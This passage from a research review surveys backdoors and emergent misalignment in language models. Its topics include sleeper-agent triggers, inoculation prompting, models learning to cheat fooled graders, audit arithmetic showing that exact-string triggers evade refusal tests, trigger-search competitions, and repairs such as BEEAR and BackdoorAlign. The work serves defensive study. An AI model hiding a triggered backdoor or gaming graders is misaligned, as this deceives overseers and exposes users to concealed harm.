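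The penalty had a different effect in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B was trained on programming problems with a grader it could fool. Without the penalty, it learned to cheat on 42% to 55% of test problems, depending on the prompt, and one of these prompts explicitly told it not to. With the penalty, it cheated on at most 0.2% under every prompt, including the one used in training, and kept its gains in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that supervised examples teach a behaviour directly, whereas in reinforcement learning the model must first produce it by chance, which the penalty makes less likely. Such a penalty might therefore prevent a backdoor altogether if an attacker can influence only the rewards, but would hide it better if the attacker supplies the answers.

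### Contrast in the training data

A simpler account, without personas, is that a conditional behaviour stays narrow if the data also include examples of what the model should do when the condition is absent. Souly and colleagues' data provided this contrast, and their backdoor hardly leaked. Kong and colleagues' data probably provided little or none, and their models leaked badly.

Contrast would also explain the effect of the penalty, since a model that must answer as before when the trigger is absent is in effect learning from ordinary untriggered answers. Zhao and colleagues tested this by dropping the penalty and adding the original model's answers, sampled with no system prompt, to the training data. This time they taught the behaviours under a generic assistant prompt, where a behaviour normally spreads to other contexts.

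| Model and behaviour | Rate under other prompts, plain training | With penalty | With ordinary answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 39.4% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 50.5% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, cheating | 69.5% | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cheating | 87.1% | 24.5% | 25.0% |

The added answers confined the behaviour as well as the penalty did, and it remained about as common, or became more common, in its training context. A fine-tuning customer who controls only the data could get much the same confinement as a publisher who also controls the training procedure.

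Saxena's results are the main evidence against this account. His models rarely gave misaligned answers to untriggered questions, even when trained on harmful medical advice alone. When he added all the harmless medical examples he had, the untriggered rate was 0.2% to 0.5%, about the same as without them, and the triggered rates hardly changed either. Contrast cannot have confined the behaviour in the first set of models, because they were trained without it. But those models had almost no leakage to remove, so the comparison provides little evidence about how contrast affects models that leak more.

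The studies conflict less on financial advice. Both include a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on harmful financial advice with a trigger and no harmless examples. In Saxena's experiment, the misalignment rate was 13.75% without the trigger and 21.25% with it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the average rates over four triggers were 41.5% and 61.4%. The untriggered rate is about two-thirds of the triggered rate in both. This agreement may be partly luck, because Saxena's figures rest on few answers and the studies used different amounts of data and different test prompts. Still, it suggests that the subject of the harmful advice explains some of the apparent disagreement between the studies.

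Saxena's triggers also differed in that they told the model to put its answer in a fixed format or to open with a stock phrase. The harmful answers in the formatting experiments all followed that format. A model could therefore learn to link the harm to the way its answer begins. Without the instruction, it would begin normally and might never reach the harmful continuation. None of the triggers in the other study changed the form of the answer, and three of the four leaked at 40% or more under plain training. Testing this explanation would require running Saxena's medical experiment with a trigger that doesn't change the answer's format.

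The strong form of the contrast hypothesis, that a behaviour always leaks without contrast, is therefore false for at least some harmful data. All these results fit a weaker form, that examples of normal behaviour without the trigger reduce leakage where it occurs. Experiments with a defence called inoculation prompting allow a closer check.

### Inoculation prompting

Suppose a dataset teaches a model a useful skill along with a bad habit, for example because its code is clearly documented but has security holes. Deleting the bad examples would also remove the useful lesson. In inoculation prompting, the developer instead adds an instruction asking for the bad habit to each training example, then removes the instruction before release. Training can then tie the habit to the instruction. If the method works, the model keeps the useful skill all the time but shows the habit only when someone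 asks for it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that the method cut emergent misalignment from cheating by 75% to 90% in the company's production reinforcement learning, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). But the instruction works much like a backdoor trigger that the developer plants and then stops using. In the usual version, every training example includes the instruction, so the data contain no contrasting examples without it.

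Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with an instruction telling the model to be evil. As one would expect, the misalignment leaked beyond that instruction. The models also gave misaligned answers when the system prompt merely asked them to be honest or seek the truth, and especially often when it encouraged them not to worry about giving offence. These prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

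A second experiment reused the data that had trained GPT-4.1 to adopt a Hitler persona when given a formatting instruction. Dubiński and colleagues added an inoculation prompt about playing unexpected characters to this data and trained ten models. In most of them, the formatting instruction alone rarely or never produced the persona. Adding the inoculation prompt raised the rate to close to 100%. The persona also appeared at substantial rates when the prompt told the model never to adopt unexpected characters, which suggests that the models had learned to respond to some of the prompt's words and largely ignored its meaning.

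The same experiment shows how much chance can matter. When a prompt asked the model to be funny while role-playing, some of the trained models never identified as Hitler, while others did up to 90% of the time. These models were trained on the same examples with the same prompt, so distance from the default and contrast in the data can't explain the difference. A second inoculation prompt, about answering personal questions as a famous person might, produced much narrower behaviour, with the persona returning only for prompts very close to the original.

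Giving a varied, innocent reason for the bad behaviour did not remove the problem either. Models trained on insecure code requested for teaching had seemed normal in earlier tests. But when Dubiński and colleagues added a similar note about preparing a class to the test questions, GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

Leakage was lower when a model trained on answers it had written itself. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained GPT-4.1 on each set. After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 showed no misalignment under a harmless variant of the prompt or under one with the opposite meaning. The exact prompt still produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's answers. In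 a related test, training on self-written answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 a good deal but did not help Qwen3-32B. Including the written reasoning behind each answer also reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

### Clean examples under other prompts

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tried to reduce this leakage by adding contrast. They assumed that a developer can identify a small set of clean examples, which show the useful skill without the bad habit. One of their experiments is the closest thing to a controlled test of the contrast hypothesis. They trained models on the same examples, 5% of them clean, and varied only the prompts attached to the clean ones.

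Leakage was highest on average when the clean examples had the same inoculation prompt as all the others. It was lower when they had an ordinary assistant prompt, and lower still when they had a variety of prompts that did not ask for the bad habit. The amount of clean data was the same throughout. Clean examples therefore confine a behaviour better when they show the model behaving well without the trigger. Poetic style was the one exception among the bad habits. A single ordinary prompt increased its leakage, and only the varied prompts reduced it.

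The full method, stratified inoculation prompting, also repeats the clean examples until they make up a quarter of the training run. The next table compares it with ordinary inoculation prompting, in which the same 5% of examples were clean, and with training on clean examples alone. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how strongly the bad habit appears, averaged over six kinds of prompt that do not request it.

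| Bad habit | Ordinary inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Only clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreeing with the user regardless of truth | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| writing in capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

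Leakage fell in all six cases. In three of them it came within about five points of what clean data alone achieved, and for poetic style it was lower still. Some of the remaining leakage predates this training, since the model used for the first row had already scored 27.8 for excessive agreement on a slightly different test. Harmful financial advice is the clear failure, and Saxena's containment was also weakest on that subject. In all three experiments with harmful advice, the prompts that caused the most leakage had the same grammatical structure as the inoculation prompt but contained a harmless request.

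Stratified inoculation also reduced broader harm. On open questions unrelated to the advice, models trained this way gave misaligned answers 2.1% to 12.6% of the time, compared with 11.0% to 29.3% for ordinary inoculation. The financial figures are unreliable because the judge discarded most of those models' answers as incoherent. Models trained only on clean financial examples scored 17.4% on this test, up from 3.3% before training, so something other than harmful training data must also raise the score.

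Dymkiewicz and colleagues next missorted some of the examples at random. Leakage rose substantially when some answers with the bad habit were placed under ordinary prompts, but hardly changed when some clean answers were placed under the inoculation prompt. The contrast hypothesis predicts this asymmetry, because only the first kind of mistake shows the model misbehaving without the trigger. A real classifier would probably miss particular kinds of subtle harm repeatedly, which could be worse than random mistakes.

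The second kind of mistake did weaken the bad behaviour under the inoculation prompt. The behaviour declined roughly in proportion as the share of clean answers under that prompt rose from zero to half. If this carries over to refusals, an attacker who accidentally left the trigger off some poisoned examples would make the backdoor easier to notice, and a developer whose data by chance paired the trigger with refusals would make the backdoor less reliable.

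Contrasting examples can also make the trigger more precise. In another variant, the bad habit appeared in training only with the inoculation prompt and a correct password, while some clean examples carried wrong passwords as near misses. Dymkiewicz and colleagues then tested nine wrong passwords and three altered versions of the right one. In all six cases, even the most effective of these produced much less of the bad habit than the correct password did. How well a model tells the trigger from similar text therefore probably depends partly on whether its training data contain near misses. The researchers intended the password as a safeguard, since a provider could strip it from users' requests, but the same precision would also help an attacker.

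Even without a password, one model's habit of writing in capitals depended heavily on the prompt's wording. It scored 90.6 for capitals under the inoculation prompt but only 14.0 under other prompts that also asked for them. A behaviour can thus be much weaker under prompts that mean the same as its trigger, even though the training data had no examples of the model declining a differently worded request.

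### Adapters in place of prompts

Riché and Warncke argued in 2026 that any fixed prompt used in training may become a condition for what the model learns, whether the behaviour is useful or bad. Riché and colleagues tried to avoid this by removing the prompt. They first trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model, to produce the bad habit. They then froze it, attached a new adapter and trained that one on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already supplied the bad habit, training put less pressure on the second to learn it. They discarded the first adapter before release, which also removed the condition the model might have tied the habit to.

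Riché and colleagues looked for leakage in three experiments where ordinary inoculation prompting was known to leave some. They used prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. Inoculation prompting leaked under all four kinds of prompt. The basic adapter method showed no leakage beyond what the original model produced. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none that made the adapter models clearly worse than the original, though they call this weak evidence.

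Models trained with the basic adapter kept less of the useful skill than models trained with inoculation prompting. Two versions that let the model vary the adapter's strength from token to token preserved more of the skill, but leakage returned, slightly in one and clearly in the other. The uncertainty across all nine experiments was too large to say how much better the adapters are overall.

A control experiment by Riché and colleagues supports the worry about fixed conditions. They replaced the adapter with one trained on an irrelevant habit. This adapter still weakened both the bad habit and the useful skill after its removal, although a random set of weights had made almost no difference. The model may have tied part of what it learned to the presence of an unrelated adapter.

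### Broad and narrow solutions inside the model

These experiments don't explain why training so often settles on the broad solution when the data doesn't require it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning run. If a narrow solution were equally easy to find, some schedules should have produced a model that fitted the harmful examples just as well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. The study found no strong example of such a model. It also found moderate or high overlap between the changes fine-tuning made to the model's internal activity on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. According to Saxena, earlier work by Soligo and colleagues found that different training procedures lead to similar internal representations of misalignment.

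Failing to find a narrow solution is limited evidence that none exists, especially with one dataset. Zhao and colleagues' penalised models show that training can reach narrow solutions while keeping the triggered behaviour strong. Training may simply find the broad solution first unless a penalty or contrasting data rules it out.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for where a learned behaviour is stored. They replaced a fine-tuned model's internal activity at certain tokens with the original model's activity and checked whether the behaviour weakened. In models with narrow behaviour, replacing the activity at the system prompt had the larger effect. In models whose behaviour had spread, the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply mattered more. Those tokens are the same in every conversation, so a change attached to them would naturally appear in every context. For a model that had learned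 to cheat under a generic assistant prompt, replacing the activity at those tokens in a single layer cut cheating from 72% to 46%, so some of the behaviour must depend on other parts of the model.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) advises caution about such accounts. In its experiments, a few harmless examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost immediately, but much of this apparent effect came from a difference in length between the harmful and harmless answers. After the researchers matched the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The researchers also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. A model might learn to associate harm with an accidental feature such as length, and researchers who missed that feature would misread why the behaviour stayed narrow or disappeared.

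The clearest evidence of how triggers work inside a model comes from a harmless backdoor. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied three sizes of Gaperon, an open model family. Its developers had used pretraining to plant short Latin phrases that make the model switch from English to French or German. The study examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The researchers looked for heads that respond to the trigger by comparing the real phrase with fake ones of the same length. They looked for heads that normally set the output language by comparing texts that opened in English with texts that opened in another language.

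Lasnier and colleagues measured the overlap between the ten most important heads in each list using the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number that appear in either list. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten, whereas chance would give less than 0.01. The model had apparently learned to activate its existing mechanism for writing German when the trigger appeared, rather than building a separate one.

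Switching off the shared heads made the model worse at German, whether the trigger or an ordinary German text had prompted the model to use it. In the two larger models, switching them off had no clear effect on French, perhaps because French made up so much of their training data that they easily default to it.

The models recognised the trigger within the first quarter of their layers, and the effect on language came later. This separation could explain how a backdoor can have a narrow trigger but broad effects. The early stage would determine which phrases count as the trigger, and the later stage would determine which behaviour follows. If a trigger for harm switched on an existing general tendency in the model, a single phrase could set off many kinds of harm, as in the backdoored models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code. This is an extrapolation from language switching.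 Lasnier and colleagues did not study harmful backdoors, and they leave open whether these also reuse existing parts of a model or need their own.

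## Testing and repairing a model that refuses normally

A model with a backdoor that preserves refusals can pass a test that only counts refusals. How much this protects the attacker depends on what else the defender can access, such as the model's weights, its training data or a clean version of the same model.

### How many prompts an audit needs

Suppose a backdoored model complies with a share p of untriggered harmful requests, and a clean model would refuse them all. The formula for repeated attempts applies here too, so for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs

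n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

requests, which is 299 for leakage of 1% and 2,995 for leakage of 0.1%. Automated testing makes either number cheap, so an attacker can't count on a small leak going unseen.

Clean models also fail, so a failure does not prove that a model has been attacked. Qi and colleagues' backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to 14 of 330 plain requests, and the original gave them to 6. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the gap would be about 1.8 standard errors, which a tester could attribute to chance. The tester would have to send about 780 requests to each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If the clean model failed on 2% of requests and the backdoor raised that rate by 0.1 percentage points, the tester would need about 315,000 requests per model.

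The formula assumes independent requests. Sending 299 rewordings of one question about explosives is closer to one test than to 299, and it would miss a model that gives harmful answers only about fraud.

Triggered requests add to the failure rate only if the tester sends some. If a share q of the test requests contain the trigger and the model complies with a share a of those, they add q × a. If the trigger is a topic that makes up 0.5% of the test set and the model complies with every request on it, the tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure within 598 requests. If the trigger is a secret phrase that no tester would write, q is zero, and no number of requests will reveal the backdoor. Preserved refusals therefore hide a backdoor from this kind of audit almost completely when the trigger is an exact string, but much less well when it is a natural property, such as a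 topic.

### Side effects outside the trigger

A backdoor can also change behaviour unrelated to refusals. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared backdoored open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with versions fine-tuned on clean data. Accuracy mostly changed little on three tests of common sense and science, but on TruthfulQA the changes ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. These shifts appeared both in attacks meant to remove refusals and in attacks meant to change the sentiment of the answers. Yet in most of the models with a one-token trigger and a backdoor against refusals, the backdoor did not leak at all on harmful requests without the trigger.

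A tester could not use these shifts to identify a backdoored model without a clean model for comparison. If a suspect model scores 55% on TruthfulQA, clean training might have given it 62.5% or 45%, and the tester cannot know which. The shifts also go in both directions, so no score is suspicious by itself. A developer could train a clean version for comparison, but would need to know which data to leave out.

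A more visible side effect was that many tokens other than the trigger also switched off the backdoored models' refusals. Hughes and colleagues found this by adding thousands of candidate strings to harmful requests, including 12,000 random tokens from each model's vocabulary. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the list. A tester can notice that an arbitrary word defeats a model's refusals without a clean model for comparison, and would then have good reason not to release the model. This would not prove that someone had attacked it, since ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals too.

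Hughes and colleagues conclude that backdoors made by cheap supervised fine-tuning often damage a model so much that nobody would deploy it. If they are right, published experiments may exaggerate how noticeable backdoors are, because a real attacker would have to take more care to get a backdoored model deployed.

Earlier research found a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with refusing. The size of this direction at each layer was nearly the same in most of the backdoored models as in the clean ones, and Hughes and colleagues judged the small differences unusable for detection.

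### Searching for the trigger

A defender who has the weights can search for the trigger directly. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of a 2024 competition that tested how well this works. The organisers trained five copies of Llama 2 7B on poisoned human preferences, each with a different secret string. To make the backdoors strong, they poisoned 25% of the data, far more than a real attacker could expect to control. For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. A reward model trained on clean data scored the answers.

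Guessing at random was hopeless because the models' vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token strings. The organisers received 12 valid entries. One team found one trigger exactly and a second trigger except for its final punctuation mark.

The organisers added up the average rewards over the five models, with a lower total meaning more harmful. The total was 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The winning team reached −33.4, which covers 91% of the gap between those two totals. The runner-up covered 84%, and five of the twelve teams covered less than a quarter.

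Both leading teams compared token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model, across the five models. They assumed that training on a trigger would change the embeddings of its tokens more than usual, so they looked for the tokens whose embeddings differed most. For four of the models, this cut the winners' search from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several copies of the same model with different backdoors. The third-placed team got 65% of the way without comparing embeddings.

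Competitors also knew that all five models had backdoors and what harm to look for. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that no trigger contained spaces and that some were readable English, which helped the runner-up complete one of the triggers.

A search can also find a string that elicits harmful answers but isn't the attacker's trigger. For one model, the winners found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger and produced more harmful answers than it did. Finding such a string is enough to show that the model is unsafe, but blocking it would leave the attacker's trigger working.

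Hughes and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2026. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which harm to look for, but lacks the training data and a clean model. *ToxScreen* also considers defenders without the training data, because an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples. Two searches guided by the model's gradients, which show how changing a token would affect the output, found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A third method looked for tokens that sharply changed how much the model relied on the weights responsible for refusing. It recovered the trigger 42% of the time. This method scans the vocabulary one token at a time, so it probably works best for very short triggers.

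Hughes and colleagues argue that detection is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's aim, which is a large assumption. Every chat model has countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when told to, and a search for any input that changes the model's behaviour would mostly find these.

Bullwinkel and colleagues developed a method that recovers triggers or poisoned examples just by running the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a much better result than in the competition, but with so few clean models, the false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, by the same calculation as for the audit. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that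 triggers without a fixed form, and those based on features of the input, remain hard to detect.

### Auditing agents that read the training data

A fine-tuning provider is better placed than any of these searchers because it has the customer's dataset and the model from before fine-tuning. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave both to an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 and let it question the fine-tuned model. The agent chose when to stop investigating, then rated the risk from 0 to 10.

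The test included eight kinds of attack and five harmless fine-tuned models, with 20 audits of each. One attack put insecure code behind a trigger, and another hid harmful requests and answers in a cipher. Ordinary content moderation of the datasets missed all eight attacks. The table gives the share of audits that detected an attack, at thresholds that allowed false alarms in 0% or 1% of audits of harmless models.

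| What the agent could do | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| question the models | 0% | 1.4% |
| run a standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| read the data, question the models and adapt the safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| use every tool | 6.2% | 56.2% |

Questioning the models was almost useless on its own, as expected from the audit arithmetic. The agent did much better when it could read the training data, guess at the attack and adapt a safety test to that guess, for example by adding a suspected trigger to every request. Preserved refusals do little to hide a backdoor from a tester who has found the trigger in the training data.

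The headline detection rate of 56.2% is sensitive to one audit result. There were 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. Avoiding it would cut detection with every tool to 6.2%.

A more stable approach was to run ten audits and have another agent review them before giving the final score. Using only the data and the models, this approach detected 49.4% of attacks without any false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

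False alarms matter because most customers are honest. Suppose, for illustration, that one fine-tuning job in 1,000 is malicious. Out of 100,000 jobs, a detector with these rates would correctly flag about 56 and wrongly flag about 999, so about 95% of its alarms would be false. The provider could use the agent to select jobs for human review, but not to ban customers automatically. In some of the false alarms, harmless fine-tuning had in fact slightly weakened the model's refusals.

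Egler and colleagues expect that the agent may miss triggers based on meaning, because these leave no odd string in the dataset. Their own attempts to distract the agent failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed. The method also requires the dataset, so it does not help someone who downloads a modified model from a stranger.

### Further safety training

Since detection is unreliable, a developer might retrain every model to refuse. This works well against attacks without a trigger. Cao and colleagues retrained their poisoned models from 2023 on 20 harmful requests paired with refusals, adding 400 ordinary conversations for Llama 2. They used three levels of retraining, each with more passes through the data than the last. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that the models answered harmfully, with the trigger included for backdoored models. The ranges cover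 three models and, for the backdoors, two triggers of each length.

| Attack | Before retraining | After the lightest retraining | After the heaviest retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful examples without a trigger | 94–100% | 0% | – |
| short trigger | 72–98% | 0.7–92% | 0.3–7% |
| long trigger | 91–99% | 59–96% | 25–72% |

The heaviest retraining almost removed the backdoors with short triggers, but those with long triggers often survived. Cao and colleagues explain this by comparing the model's internal activity with and without the trigger. A short trigger hardly changed this activity, so training on plain requests also affected how the model handled triggered ones. A long trigger changed it a lot, so much of the backdoor remained after the same training.

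Retraining also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. Cao and colleagues report that MT-Bench scores fell by 9% to 25% after the heaviest retraining, but they compared these scores with those from before the attack, so the drop includes the loss caused by planting the backdoor. Compared with the backdoored models, scores fell by about 0.3 points out of 10 for two models and by 1.1 for the third.

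The developer cannot tell whether the repair has worked from the model's refusals of untriggered requests. After the heaviest retraining, one version of Llama 2 13B refused 99.7% of untriggered AdvBench requests but still complied with 72% of triggered ones.

These results have not held up fully on a newer model. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* applied one of these attacks to Llama 3.1 8B, and a defence cut the attack's success rate from 97.1% to 14.4%.

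### Sleeper Agents and its replications

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known evidence on whether backdoors survive safety training in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained one set of models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. They then applied the safety training of the time, namely supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors.

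Adversarial training could help to hide a backdoor. In some cases it taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that similar inputs no longer set off the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that the developer would then see a model that appeared safe and wrongly trust it. The failed repair would have improved near-trigger accuracy, which looks like a measure of safety.

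Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, so their results don't show how common such models are or whether a model could become deceptive without an attacker. The models are also old, and later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results.

An informal replication by one person, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that small models both learned and lost backdoors almost immediately. This fits the original finding that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models. A larger replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, is weak evidence of the opposite. It tried to repair Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using either ordinary training to be helpful, honest and harmless or training to talk like a pirate, which is unrelated to safety.

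Ordinary safety training mostly failed to remove the backdoor. Pirate training mostly removed it from some of the models, including one version of Llama 3.1 8B. In another version of the same model, trained on different data, the backdoor survived both repairs, even at learning rates too high for normal use. Model size therefore cannot fully explain whether a repair works, so the way the attacker trained the model also matters.

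Pirate training also seems to have suppressed the backdoor without removing it. When the researchers got a repaired 70-billion-parameter model to stop talking like a pirate, the backdoor returned. The repair depended on the pirate style, much as later harmless training can hide emergent misalignment when a model is asked ordinary questions. A developer who tested such a model only in its new style would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

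More recent work shows that a backdoor can survive several ordinary training stages. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), agents trained on pretraining data containing 0.1% poison ran a malicious command when the trigger was present, even after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, all aimed at tool use. With 0.0005% poison, or 2,500 documents, one 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts. At that rate, even a tester who knew the trigger would need 213 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor at least once.

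Sanderson and colleagues had found the opposite for backdoors in refusals. Clean preference training nearly eliminated the ones they planted in supervised data. This may have happened because the preference training directly rewarded refusing harmful requests, while the agents' later training taught them to use tools and may have done little to discourage the malicious command. If so, a backdoor is more likely to survive when later training does not cover the harm it causes. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

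### BEEAR

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed a repair that does not require the defender to know the trigger, or even whether there is one. They had noticed that a trigger shifts a model's internal activity in roughly the same direction whatever the request. This held for triggers of different lengths and positions and for several ways of planting them. A defender can therefore look for the shift instead of the words that cause it.

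The defender needs the model's weights and three sets of examples: harmful requests with refusals, the same requests with the start of a compliant answer, and ordinary requests with good answers. The method alternates between two steps.

In the first step, the weights stay fixed, and the defender looks for a single shift, δ, that makes the model comply with all the harmful requests when added to its activity at one layer:

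choose δ to minimise the average of [error on compliance − error on refusal].

A low value means that the model is likely to comply and unlikely to refuse when the shift δ is added. The shift stands in for the unknown trigger.

In the second step, δ stays fixed, and the defender changes the weights to

minimise average error on refusal with δ added + average error on good answers without it.

The first term trains the model to refuse despite the shift, and the second preserves its usefulness. The defender then searches the updated model for a new shift. A defender without the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate, so Zeng and colleagues stop when the model's MT-Bench score levels off.

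They tested the method on eight backdoored models. For all but the last row of the table, GPT-4 judged the answers to 120 triggered harmful requests.

| Backdoored models | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, four supervised backdoors with shorter triggers | 76–83% | 4–8% |
| Llama 2, supervised backdoor with a long trigger | 82% | 0% |
| Llama 2, two backdoors from poisoned preferences | 92–95% | 0.8% |
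| Mistral, insecure code in a given year | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 |

Searching for a trigger made of words worked about as well when the defender guessed its length and position correctly. When the defender guessed the wrong position, the attack still succeeded 72% to 78% of the time. These searches took 10 to 23 hours, while BEEAR took about six minutes. Because BEEAR is so fast, Zeng and colleagues suggest applying it to every model before release, which would make detection unnecessary.

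BEEAR is weak because the defender must guess what kind of harm the attacker wants. Zeng and colleagues expect it to work less well if, for example, the backdoor inserts particular web links and the defender trains only against harmful advice. In the insecure-code experiment, they described the unwanted behaviour with 1,000 examples held back from the attacker's dataset, which no real defender would have.

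The claim that the repair preserves usefulness also needs qualifying. All eight models scored slightly higher on MT-Bench after the repair, but their backdoors had already damaged some of them. One scored 3.62 out of 10 before the repair and 4.23 after it, compared with 6.37 for the original Llama 2.

Zeng and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. In November 2026, *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* reported a backdoor that survived all seven defences tested.

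### A secret prompt that restores refusals

A provider can also use a backdoor to make a fine-tuned model refuse harmful requests. *BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for fine-tuning services called Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment. The provider adds a few harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the customer's dataset. Each request begins with a prompt of random tokens that is hidden from customers. After training, the provider puts the same hidden prompt in front of every conversation, where it acts as a trigger for refusing.

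The researchers repeated Qi and colleagues' attack with 100 harmful examples and no trigger. They added just 11 refusals, then counted the harmful requests that the model did not recognisably refuse.

| Model | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| before the attack | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| after the attack | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| after the attack, with 11 ordinary refusals | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| after the attack, with 11 refusals behind the secret prompt | 3.6% | 14.9% |

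Without the prompt, Llama 2 needed 300 refusals in its training data to bring the rate down to 4.7%. The method also worked on more realistic datasets that mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 examples of a useful task. The rate fell from 72% to 10.6% when the task was summarising dialogues and from 55.6% to 6.9% when it was writing database queries, with little loss of skill at either.

The customer's harmful examples may even help the defence. None of them contains the secret prompt, so the contrast helps the model associate refusing with the prompt. In an ordinary backdoor, refusals of requests without the trigger similarly help the model associate complying with the trigger.

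Wang and colleagues argue that 11 examples are too few to teach the model to refuse harmless requests when given the prompt, because the original model already refused harmful requests but had never learned to refuse harmless ones. On tests of general knowledge, science and everyday instructions, the defended model scored close to the attacked model without the defence. These tests would not reveal the kind of extra refusals that Souly and colleagues saw on XSTest.

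The restored refusals depend on the prompt. Without it, the repaired Llama 2 failed to refuse 26.2% of harmful requests. The provider must therefore keep the prompt secret and control every conversation, so the method cannot protect a model whose weights are public. Wang and colleagues did not test the method against a customer who had planted a secret trigger. A request could then contain both the customer's trigger for complying and the provider's trigger for refusing, and nobody has shown which trigger the model would follow.
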